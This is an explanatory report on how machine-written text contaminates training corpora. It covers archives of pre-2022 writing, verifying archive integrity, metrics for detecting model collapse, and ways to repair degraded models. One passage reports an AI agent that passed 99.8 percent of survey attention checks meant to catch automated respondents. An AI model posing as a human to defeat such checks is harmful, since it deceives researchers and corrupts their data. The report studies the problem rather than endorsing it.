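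If a page was reliably archived before 30 November 2022, ChatGPT did not write it. Another model could have, because OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to selected developers since 2020 and to most others since November 2021. A cautious archivist could exclude everything after 2019, but would then lose nearly everything people wrote about the Covid-19 pandemic. For English, that loss seems too great, since the detector in the Pew study flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. For languages in which machine translations fill much of the web, even a 2019 cutoff may be too late to exclude machine-written text.

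### What the archives hold

The largest archives were not designed to preserve human writing for AI developers, and each has large gaps:

| Collection | What it holds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages since 2008, in regular crawls | Pages behind logins, sites with few links, long files cut short |
| Internet Archive | Over a trillion web pages, from 1996 on | Sites that block it, pages it never visited |
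| Institutional Books | 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library | Most of the 20th century, most non-European languages |
| Boston Public Library newspapers | 1.47 million pages, 1795 to 1930 | Everywhere outside Massachusetts |

The Internet Archive passed a trillion pages in autumn 2025 (Lab News, *Epochs of contamination*). *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller collection of books that Google scanned for Harvard from 2006 onwards. It contains 242 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the 22 trillion used to train K2-Horizon's models. The text is therefore free of chatbot output, but a third of the catalogue entries have no usable date. Of the dated entries, 89 percent fall between 1820 and 1920.

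English, German and French make up three quarters of the text. Software detected 379 languages, but roughly 150 have fewer than a million tokens each, about as many as four average volumes contain. Some of those detections are probably wrong.

Copyright explains much of the gap in the years that freely shareable text covers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, could include American books published before 1929, and that limit moves forward by a year each January. Web archives begin only in the 1990s, so little freely shareable text dates from the six decades in between. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) adds that historical books can reflect cultures very different from today's, which makes them a poor substitute for recent ones.

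Developers have trained working models on old text alone. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes two that draw on the Harvard books. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Because this text predates chatbots, the models cannot have picked up a chatbot's habits from it, but they also learned nothing from it about later events such as the Second World War.

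The same team prepared a new edition of the Harvard collection that marks duplicates, languages and the material at the front and back of each book, so that users can decide what to leave out. A filter that kept only English would discard half the collection. The new edition drops page numbers and running headers, but the 2025 release still has the unmodified text.

Old text can also pass through a new model on its way into an archive. The Boston Public Library and Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative used machine learning to divide old newspaper pages into 83 million articles and other items, and to transcribe them again. According to *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026), a vision-language model produced over 16 billion tokens of text. In a funeral notice from 1910, the older software had transcribed a surname as "a eyo", and the new transcript has "Prevost". The new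 text is much better for readers, but such models can make mistakes that look plausible, so an archive also needs to keep the page images and the older transcript.

### Why companies are buying old books

The text of a printed book can't change after printing, so an old copy is better evidence of the text's age than a date on a web page. Many books are also missing from the web. In 2026, second-hand booksellers in several countries reported large orders for seemingly unrelated titles, and some suspected that AI companies were behind them.

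The best evidence comes from *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. A bookseller hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books, which travelled through Wisconsin to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there said that they cut off bindings, scan the pages and destroy the books. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to develop and improve its products and services. This establishes that one of the largest AI companies is buying books, but a single parcel can't show how much of the boom in sales is due to AI companies.

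Other reports are less conclusive. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, examined a list of 3,001 titles that a company called 2077AI sent to an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, the years a buyer would choose to get the newest text written before ChatGPT. But the email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer questions. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, advertised bulk purchasing for AI training, then removed the page and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

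Court records revealed that Anthropic bought millions of books, scanned them and discarded the originals. The company told Sataua that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, a federal judge held that the scanning was fair use, partly because each digital copy replaced a printed one and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared it. This reasoning gives companies little incentive to deposit their scans in a library.

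Losing one copy of most titles hardly matters. A bookseller quoted in Fine Books Magazine's *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* says that 80 percent of the books sold to bulk buyers had been listed for 15 or 20 years and would probably have been thrown away or donated. The seller cancelled orders for several books that seemed too rare or important to risk. The danger is greatest for a local history or minority-language pamphlet with only a few surviving copies. If a company destroys the last one, the text may survive in a private corpus where nobody else can read it or check the scan.

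### Showing that an archive has not changed

Even a genuine archive from 2021 loses much of its value if someone could have altered it since. The owner can sign a manifest that lists every file's hash, and anyone can check the files against it. But the owner could change a page, update its hash and sign a new manifest with an old date. Somebody else, such as a national library or a timestamping service, therefore has to hold a dated copy of the manifest.

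They don't need the whole list. A method called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For four files with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the final value is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\,\|\,h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. A change to any file changes $R$. To check the first file against $R$, a user needs only $h_2$ and the combined hash of the other pair. In an archive of 2.2 billion pages, checking one page takes 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

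Showing what an archive contained in 2015 takes hashes or copies from that time, because a manifest made in 2026 can't establish it. Many older captures have only the weaker SHA-1 hashes, but nobody has shown a practical way to make a new file match an existing file's SHA-1. An old hash is therefore still good evidence if an outsider saved it at the time. Copies of derived datasets also help. Many laboratories hold C4, which Google researchers made from an April 2019 crawl, so nobody could quietly rewrite those pages in every copy.

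Independent copies also protect against loss. Attackers hit the Internet Archive in 2024, a year after a court ruled against it for lending digital copies of books. Suppose each of three copies has a 2 percent chance of disappearing within ten years. If the risks are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 8 in a million. But if one organisation holds them all and has a 1 percent chance of closing in that time, the overall risk is at least 1 percent, however many copies it makes. The copies should have different owners, preferably in different countries.

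### How quickly a frozen archive goes out of date

Some facts last much longer than others. If facts of a certain kind change at a steady rate, and $\tau$ is the average number of years between changes, the share that is still correct after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

The values of $\tau$ here are rough guesses, but the differences between them are realistic:

| Kind of fact | Years between changes | Still correct after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
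|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a shop | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Head of a government | 4 | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| Address of a company | 10 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Name of a town | 100 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An archive that ends in 2021 is now about five years out of date, so it would give the wrong head of government for most countries. Keeping the date with each document reduces this problem. "She is the prime minister" may now be false, but it is still true that a newspaper called her the prime minister in 2021.

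Vocabulary changes more slowly, but it has become hard to measure, as the end of wordfreq shows. Wordfreq is a free database of how often people use words in many languages, built from web pages, social media and other sources. Its developer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating the data in 2024 and explained the decision in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. The data runs to about 2021, so it can't include the word "ChatGPT".

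Speer's main reason was that nobody had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Models used the word "delve" so often that its overall frequency had risen about tenfold. Two other sources, X and Reddit, had cut off access to their data or started charging for it. Speer also no longer wanted to collect text in bulk when most people who did so were training generative AI.

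In principle, someone could subtract the machine text from the counts. If models wrote a share $m$ of the text, the frequency of a word in the whole collection is

$$f = (1-m)\,f_{\text{human}} + m\,f_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words overall and 28 times per million in model output. If models wrote 30 percent of the text, people use the word about 2.3 times per million. If models wrote 33 percent, people use it about 1.1 times per million. An error of three percentage points in the machine share therefore roughly halves the estimate, and estimates of that share from current surveys of the web differ by much more than three points. The correction fails for the words that models have made popular, though it works well for ordinary words, which people and models use about equally often.

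A sample of writing known to be human would avoid the problem, but it has to be large. The relative random error in a count of $N$ occurrences is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so measuring a word's frequency to within about 10 percent takes 100 occurrences. If people use the word twice per million words, the sample must contain 50 million words.

### Do paid writers still write?

Paying people to write new text does not guarantee that the text is human, because many of them use language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by hiring 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector trained for the task that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and other kinds of work may be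 less affected because models are good at summarising.

Surveys have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 percent of participants recruited through Prolific, another online marketplace, said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher. Standard attention checks offer little protection against full automation. In a 2025 study by the political scientist Sean Westwood, an AI agent that filled in surveys passed 99.8 percent of these checks. The study did not measure how many respondents use such agents. All these figures predate the models of late 2026, and the true rates may have risen or fallen since.

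In a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues tried to discourage workers from using models. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, for example, cut the share who did from about 30 percent to about 15 percent. Workers who were asked not to use models also left more essential information out of their summaries, so a buyer who pays only for polished work gives them a reason to use a model anyway.

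In stricter designs, writers can work in a supervised room on a computer without internet access, while software records every keystroke and revision. Paying by the hour removes the reward for finishing quickly, and a short interview afterwards can reveal whether the writers know their own text. Questions about what the writer saw or did are better than requests for a summary, because a model has no information about those experiences. Novels and scientific papers take too long to write in a supervised session, so the surest methods produce a narrow range of writing. A useful collection also needs work from authors who are willing to share their drafts.

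Human ratings are harder to protect than human prose. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on their preferences. A click on "A is better" leaves no text for a detector to examine, and a model could have made the choice. The only good evidence that a person made it is a record of how they worked.

### A small stream of well-documented writing

No organisation could supervise enough writing to train a large model, but a reference set used to check the rest of the corpus can be much smaller. NOAA similarly uses a small network of well-sited weather stations to check older stations. Each year, the organisers would collect new writing from a planned mix of languages, regions, ages and subjects, and keep each text with its drafts, a record of the working conditions and the writer's consent.

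One use is to measure how often detectors misjudge current human writing, which older pages can't show. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the random error in an estimate from $n$ texts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 10,000 texts. Testing 20 groups of writers separately would take 20 times as many, so the organisers have to choose which groups to prioritise. These should include people who write in minority languages or in a language they are still learning, since a bad filter would harm them most.

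At 500 words each, 10,000 texts come to 5 million words. If writers earn 20 cents a word, the writing costs $1 million a year, and supervision might cost as much again. A government or a group of universities could afford that. But 5 million words a year is far too few to track a word that people use twice per million words, because it would appear only about ten times a year. Pooling ten years of texts would give the 100 occurrences needed, but would miss any quick change.

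The organisers would have to publish some texts so that others can check their work, but keep some private, because once a text is online, developers may train on it and people who want to fool detectors may study it. Whenever the collection procedure changes, the organisers should run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that users can tell a change in the writing from a change in the procedure.

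Volunteers will not be typical writers. Someone who lets software record every keystroke may write more carefully than usual, and many good writers will refuse. This bias matters less for comparisons between years if the same kinds of people keep volunteering. Writers who hold a human-authorship certificate could add longer works, but as a separate group, because the evidence behind a certificate is usually weaker than a keystroke record.

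### Blocking, copyright and erasure

New writing on the web is becoming harder to collect, even when it is clearly human, because more sites are using a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. The Data Provenance Initiative reported in 2024 that, within about a year, sites had fully restricted AI crawlers from more than 5 percent of the text in the C4 web dataset, and from more than 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The restricted sites probably include many of the best sources of new human writing.

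Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, since a chatbot can use their reporting to answer readers' questions without sending anyone to their sites. But blocking can also affect archives that have other purposes. In August 2025, Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Future historians may lose access to the discussions, while a company that can pay Reddit for the data still gets them. An agreement to save pages now and open them to the public years later would address some of the publishers' concerns.

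Requests for erasure conflict with permanent storage. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. The law makes an exception for archiving in the public interest if erasure would seriously impair the archive's purpose. A national library has a good chance of qualifying, but a company that keeps a corpus for commercial training has a much weaker case.

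An archive can delete a page and still show that the rest are intact. If the pages are in a Merkle tree, the archive erases the text, keeps the page's hash, and records the date and general reason for the deletion. The other pages still match the published value of $R$. However, a hash alone can be enough to recover a short, predictable text. If the page said only "Maria Silva owes €500", anyone could hash a list of likely names and amounts until one matched. The archive should therefore add a long random number to each page before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

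Independent copies protect an archive from tampering but make it slower to delete a page, so each holder should agree in advance to carry out valid deletion requests. This agreement doesn't cover people who downloaded the archive years ago, and it doesn't remove the page's influence from a model that has already trained on it.

### Who controls the old data?

Burden and colleagues argue that clean human data could entrench the companies that have it. Anyone who crawled the web before 2022 has a copy nearly free of machine text, while a newcomer has to start with a web full of it. Companies that run email, messaging or grammar-checking services have an even greater advantage, because they hold huge amounts of private writing that no crawler reached. Even a well-funded newcomer may be unable to catch up, since the owners can refuse to sell their data.

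They see a similar barrier in human feedback. A company with a popular chatbot can ask millions of users which of two answers they prefer. A new company has few users until its product is good, and it can't easily improve the product without them.

Existing competition law gives newcomers limited help in getting access to human data. Under European law, a newcomer who demands access generally has to show that the data's owner dominates a market, that refusing access is an abuse and that the refusal has no justification. The owner can cite copyright, privacy or trade secrets to justify refusing. Germany introduced a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has yet to prove effective, perhaps because start-ups would rather work with large companies than sue them.

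They therefore suggest a new international system. A trusted organisation could hold the clean datasets, give access to developers who can show they need them, and collect fees for a fund that pays the main contributors. Access might be free for non-commercial research. For sensitive data, they mention federated learning, in which training happens where the data is stored and only the resulting changes to the model leave. The proposed system resembles existing treaties on plant genetic resources, which require those who profit from a shared resource to give something back.

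The claim about newcomers looks too strong for public web text. Common Crawl's archives from before 2022 are free to download, and Harvard has released nearly a million books. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, built one of the leading models from a crawl that it knew contained answers from OpenAI's models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that nobody needs to set old data aside, because the leading laboratories already have it. Burden and colleagues see that as part of the problem, but it is a serious problem only for data that outsiders can't get.

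Most of that data is private, which makes compulsory sharing hard to defend. People who wrote emails in 2012 did not agree to let their email provider train a model on them, let alone the provider's competitors. Federated learning trains a model without moving the messages, but the model can memorise parts of them and reproduce them later. For scanned books, a court that accepted private scanning might not accept passing the scans to competitors.

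A shared store of pre-2022 text would also lose value as it aged. Burden and colleagues say it is uncertain how badly contamination will affect future models, but they justify acting now as a precaution. Public money would therefore probably do more good preserving endangered books and paying for new, documented writing that every developer can use than forcing companies to open their old email archives.

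## How would degradation be detected, and what would it take to reverse it?

A corpus and a model need separate tests because either can be damaged without the other. If a filter deletes most of the Galician pages in a corpus, a model trained earlier on the full version can still write good Galician. A developer with an intact archive can also train a poor model by giving machine text too much weight in the training mixture.

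The owner of a corpus can test it without training a model, by comparing it with an older copy or a sample of human text, as SynthSentry does. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, uses a measure called rare-word coverage, which counts how many words outside the 1,000 most common still appear in the corpus. Le started with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and a basic model that predicts each word mainly from the previous two. After 12 generations of training on model output alone, the corpus kept a fifth of its original rare words. It kept three quarters when 30 percent of every generation's text was fresh human writing.

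Those losses were within three percentage points of what random sampling alone would cause. A developer could have used word counts to predict the damage to such a simple model.

Coverage can also be misleading. One of Le's filters favoured sentences with rare words, which raised the share of rare words kept from 20 to 56 percent. But the model's perplexity on human text rose twelvefold, compared with about eightfold without the filter, because many of the rare words were in garbled sentences.

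A corpus can also lose words that the model still has. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, the language model that Shumailov and colleagues used. After ten generations, the corpus kept 59 percent of its rare words, compared with the 33 percent expected from sampling alone. Every generation started from OPT-125m's original weights, which probably resupplied some of the missing words.

### Which measures react first?

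Developers often judge a model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. This average barely changes when the model gets worse only on rare content, so measuring loss separately on common and rare content shows the damage sooner.

Le did this with 20,700 abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, all newer than OPT-125m's original training data. Each generation's training text was 30 percent human. The later generations had higher loss than a model trained only on human text, by 0.48 for rare words and 0.21 for common ones. They typically gave the correct word 62 percent as much probability as the human-only model did when the word was rare ($e^{-0.48}$), and 81 percent as much when it was common.

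A rare token doesn't always represent a rare idea. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a model trained on Common Crawl text that had a high loss on a full stop followed by a blank line, a token that was uncommon in its training data. Measurements of rare-word loss should therefore exclude punctuation and formatting.

Facts can be split by rarity too. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) groups them by how often the training data mentions them and gives the rarer groups more weight:

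$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-0.05\,l_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on group $i$, and $l_i$ is the smallest number of mentions that puts a fact in that group. The accuracies and question shares in this example are invented:

| Mentions in the training data | Weight | Share of benchmark questions | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
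| 1 to 9 | 0.951 | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 10 to 99 | 0.607 | 20% | 60% | 58% |
| 100 or more | 0.007 | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| **Benchmark average** | | | 78% | 81% |
| **Weighted towards rare facts** | | | 42% | 32% |

The new model cannot reproduce half of the rarest facts that the old one could, yet its benchmark score has risen three points because most of the questions are about well-known things.

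Real benchmarks can have the same blind spot. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text. One, with 600 million parameters, beat a Microsoft model six times its size on a test of facts about Wikipedia subjects. But the paper points out that a model can't report facts that weren't in its training data, so one trained on articles about elephants doesn't learn about giraffes. A test with questions only about elephants wouldn't detect that gap.

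Another early sign is that a model's answers become more alike. To measure this, a tester gives the model the same prompt many times, pools the answers and calculates

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Suppose a model completes "The village is known for" four times, answering "its old stone bridge" twice, "its old stone church" once and "its annual onion fair" once. The answers contain eight three-word sequences, five of them distinct, so the distinct-3 score is 0.63. If a later model answers "its old stone bridge" every time, the score falls to 0.25. Longer samples repeat more phrases, so the tester should compare samples of equal size.

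Drayson and colleagues used a related score, which measures repetition within each document. At a slightly reduced sampling temperature, SmolLM2's diversity score fell from 83 to 24 out of 100 over nine rounds of training on its own output. The share of next tokens the model predicted correctly fell only from 47.9 to 46.4 percent.

High diversity can also be a bad sign. When GPT-2 picked words at random according to their probabilities, its diversity score rose from 95 to almost 100, while its score for resemblance to human writing fell from 90 to 7. Human text scored 89 for diversity, so a large move from that score in either direction is a warning sign.

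Xie and Hu suggest monitoring signs of degradation such as entropy, distinct phrases and performance on rare entities, and setting thresholds for going back to an earlier model. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) counts a rare group as lost when the model's coverage of it drops below a set fraction of the group's share in reference data.

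Checking such a threshold takes many samples. Suppose a dialect should appear in 0.1 percent of a model's answers, and the developer wants to know if its share has halved. Among 10,000 answers, the expected count would fall from 10 to 5, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Among 100,000, it would fall from 100 to 50, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain.

### Training matched models

None of these measures identifies the cause of a decline. A model may do worse on rare facts because it was trained on machine text, or because its developer used fewer old books or changed the training method. The most informative test is to train models that differ only in their data and compare them on human text of known date.

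It takes at least three models of the same size, trained in the same way on the same number of tokens. These invented figures show their loss on rare words:

| Training data | Human text from 2019 | Human text from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Archive up to 2021 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Half archive, half recent web text | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Half archive, half recent human text | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The third model was trained on text about the same events as the second, but without the machine text. Its loss on the 2026 text is 0.3 lower than the second model's, and that difference is the harm done by the machine text. Comparing only the first two models could hide this harm, because adding recent web text lowers the loss on 2026 text, and its coverage of newer events could account for the whole improvement.

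Evaluators need good evidence that people wrote the test documents. Otherwise, a model trained on machine text would score higher for predicting the machine text in the test.

Most developers lack enough well-documented recent writing to train the third model. They could instead take the recent web text and replace the pages that a good detector flags with unflagged pages from the same period and on the same subjects. This substitution would probably understate the damage, because the detector would also remove some unusual human writing.

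The training process itself can make a model worse, so it is useful to have a further control trained only on real text. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly trains a language model with 0, 10 or 100 percent real text. If the model trained on 100 percent real text also gets worse, synthetic data can't be the whole explanation.

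In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran part of this comparison. They trained a separate model on each year's text in each of three web datasets, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Every model had 411 million parameters and was trained on 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each model on text from every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year.

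The model did worse the further apart in years its training text and test text were. Predicting later text from earlier text was also harder than the reverse. This is good evidence that an old archive becomes less useful for predicting new text, but it doesn't show how machine text affects a model, because the drift began long before 2022. Machine text, as measured by a detector, increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, and this increase may have sped up the later drift.

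Changes in the crawl affected the results too. In 2017, Common Crawl began to cover more sites, and the number of sites doubled in one of the datasets and tripled in the other two. The test text came from the same datasets as the training text, so test text from recent years presumably contains machine text as well.

The years before 2022 are still a useful baseline. If adding a year of web text had a steady effect on loss on rare words until 2022, and a clearly worse effect afterwards, machine text would be a likely cause. Training each of these models took about $2\times10^{19}$ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, which is within reach of many universities. But models this small learn few rare facts, so they can't be used to find out which ones a frontier model has lost.

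Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all the text up to a given year with models trained on only the latest five years. The latter were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but not research preprints. Developers therefore have a good reason to favour recent text, which is also the most likely to contain model output.

### Does fresh human data repair a model?

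The remedy that needs the fewest resources is to give human text more weight and continue training. Le found that fresh human text can stop a decline. Over ten generations of training on its own output, OPT-125m's perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102. It levelled off at 68 when a tenth of each generation's data was fresh human text, and at 52 when half was. But these models received human text from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether adding it later would repair a degraded model.

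*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a better way to test repair. It takes checkpoints from successive stages of a decline and fine-tunes each one on synthetic text mixed with 0.5, 2 or 10 percent real data. Comparing the results can show how late in the decline a developer can still intervene.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a degraded model. They first trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1.2 million tokens of short, popular tweets, which made it worse at several tasks. They then trained it on up to 50,000 ordinary instruction examples, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of general web text, which helped less.

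| Test | Original score | After the tweets | Remaining gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning | 77.2 | 57.2 | 17.3 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 71.0 | 9.0 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 17.4 |

The repair recovered more than half of the loss on long texts but very little of the loss in reasoning. This is weak evidence about model collapse, because the tweets were chosen for their length and popularity, not because a model wrote them. The amount of clean text was also tiny compared with ordinary pretraining. Training on long, unpopular tweets lowered the reasoning score to 72.1, so about a quarter of the reasoning loss came from training on tweets of any kind.

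A model can relearn a fact when human text containing it returns to the training data. Le showed this with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. In one version, each model started from the previous one's weights and trained on new text that was 30 percent human. These models eventually gave the right city for 65 percent of the people. Models that restarted from OPT-125m's original weights every round reached only 55 percent, even with entirely human text, because they couldn't build on earlier training.

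### Going back to a checkpoint

If more training doesn't help, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the damage. The weights of a 100-billion-weight model take up only about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, though resuming training exactly where it stopped requires saving more than the weights. The main drawback is having to repeat the training that came after the checkpoint.

Le's experiment with paper abstracts suggests that restarting from the original weights can be worthwhile. The extra loss on rare words settled at about 0.48 when every generation restarted from those weights, but reached 0.83 and was still rising when each generation continued from the previous one's weights.

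Going back also discards useful knowledge. In another version of the fictional world, 40 percent of the people moved to a different city between generations. With 30 percent human text, models that kept their predecessors' weights gave the right city for 28 percent of people and an outdated city for 21 percent. Models that restarted gave the right city for 12 percent and an outdated city for 8 percent.

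A checkpoint helps only if the developer knows what data the model had been trained on when it was saved. Suppose a training run uses 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them from the recent web. If the developer mixes the recent text in evenly, even an early checkpoint has been trained on some of it, and removing its influence means starting again. If the recent text all comes at the end, the developer can return to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and repeat only the last quarter of the run. This order may have another benefit, since Thomas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pilchen and others in which chronological training made a model's factual knowledge more current.

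### Retraining from the archive

Training a new model on archived human text costs far more, but it avoids carrying over the old model's losses. It can't restore anything missing from the archive, and the archive must be supplemented with newer writing.

The developer also has to check whether a damaged model selected the archived documents or wrote the fine-tuning examples, since either could bring back some of its faults. It makes sense to retrain a small model and see whether the tail measures improve before paying for a full-size one.

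### Removing the influence of particular data

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen documents without retraining the whole model. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact way to do this. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But unmarked machine text would probably be in all 20 parts, so every model would need retraining. Each model also trains on only a twentieth of the data, which makes rare facts harder to learn.

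Approximate methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. They take less computation than retraining the model without that material, but the result is hard to verify. In a 2024 study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, models treated with methods designed to protect their other abilities still showed about 21 percent of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. After the team compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely, the figure rose to 83 percent. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Newer methods may do better, but the only sure check is to compare the result with a model trained without the data.

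Even perfect unlearning couldn't restore rare content that a model never learned. It is better suited to correcting a specific fault caused by particular documents, which someone has to find first.

### Tracing one faulty model

Suppose a model that rewrites encyclopedia entries has been inventing founding dates for small towns. Its output is in two of five datasets, each with 2 million documents. Developers have used the datasets to train four other models, called Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm:

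| Dataset | Documents from the faulty model | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Alder, Elm |
| 2 | 300,000 | Alder, Birch |
| 3 | 0 | Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| 4 | 100,000 | Birch |
| 5 | 0 | Cedar, Elm |

Cedar's developers also fine-tuned it on answers that Alder wrote. The faulty model has therefore influenced three of the four models, one of them indirectly.

If every document's record names the model that generated it, a search finds the 400,000 documents in datasets 2 and 4. If 2 percent of those records name the wrong model, the search misses about 8,000 documents. The training records then show that Alder and Birch were exposed, and the record of Cedar's fine-tuning data leads back to Alder. Elm's developers learn that they have nothing to fix. The developers of the other three models can test them on founding dates, because exposure alone doesn't prove that a model learned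 the mistakes. They can also replace the rewritten entries with the originals, if someone kept them.

Without records, the investigation might begin when a user notices that Alder gives the wrong date for a town. Suppose the five datasets contain 2 million machine-written documents from several models. The owner runs the detector from the million-page example, which catches 95 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. It flags 1.98 million documents, but only 380,000 of them (19 percent) came from the faulty model. Deleting everything flagged would remove 80,000 human documents and about 1.5 million from other models, and would still leave 20,000 from the faulty one.

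The investigators could search for founding dates and check them against a reliable source, but that wouldn't find the faulty model's other mistakes. A watermark would help if the model used one and the investigators had the key. The errors in Cedar would be the hardest to trace, because none of its pretraining datasets contains the faulty model's text. Cedar's developers might find the wrong dates without ever learning that they came through Alder.

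### What no archive can reverse

An archive can't restore something that nobody saved, such as a forum that closed before a crawler reached it or a story that nobody wrote down. Fewer things may get written down if people ask a language model instead of finding things out for themselves.

Le works out the consequences in a mathematical model but hasn't tested its predictions on real users. In the model, if finding out the truth uses up 30 percent of the value of a right answer, people keep switching to the AI model until it is right only 70 percent of the time. At that point they are no better off than without it, and fewer of them are producing new knowledge to archive. If checking an answer is easy enough, people do much better.

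Retraining a model on old text also doesn't undo chatbots' influence on how people write, though that influence seems uneven. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* reports that words models favour became less common in the news writing of eight languages after 2022. Researchers can at least use an archive of older writing to see what has changed.

Correcting a faulty model doesn't always undo the decisions already made with it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied a gene-expression dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 variables. In each generation, a model produced the labels for the next, and a screening program used those labels to decide which variables to keep. The selection drifted away from what the real labels would have produced. Refitting the final model with real labels didn't make up for this, because the program had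 already discarded useful variables.

A library could make the same mistake by letting a model choose which of 10,000 donated letters to scan and then throwing the rest away. It couldn't later use a better model to choose again from the full set.
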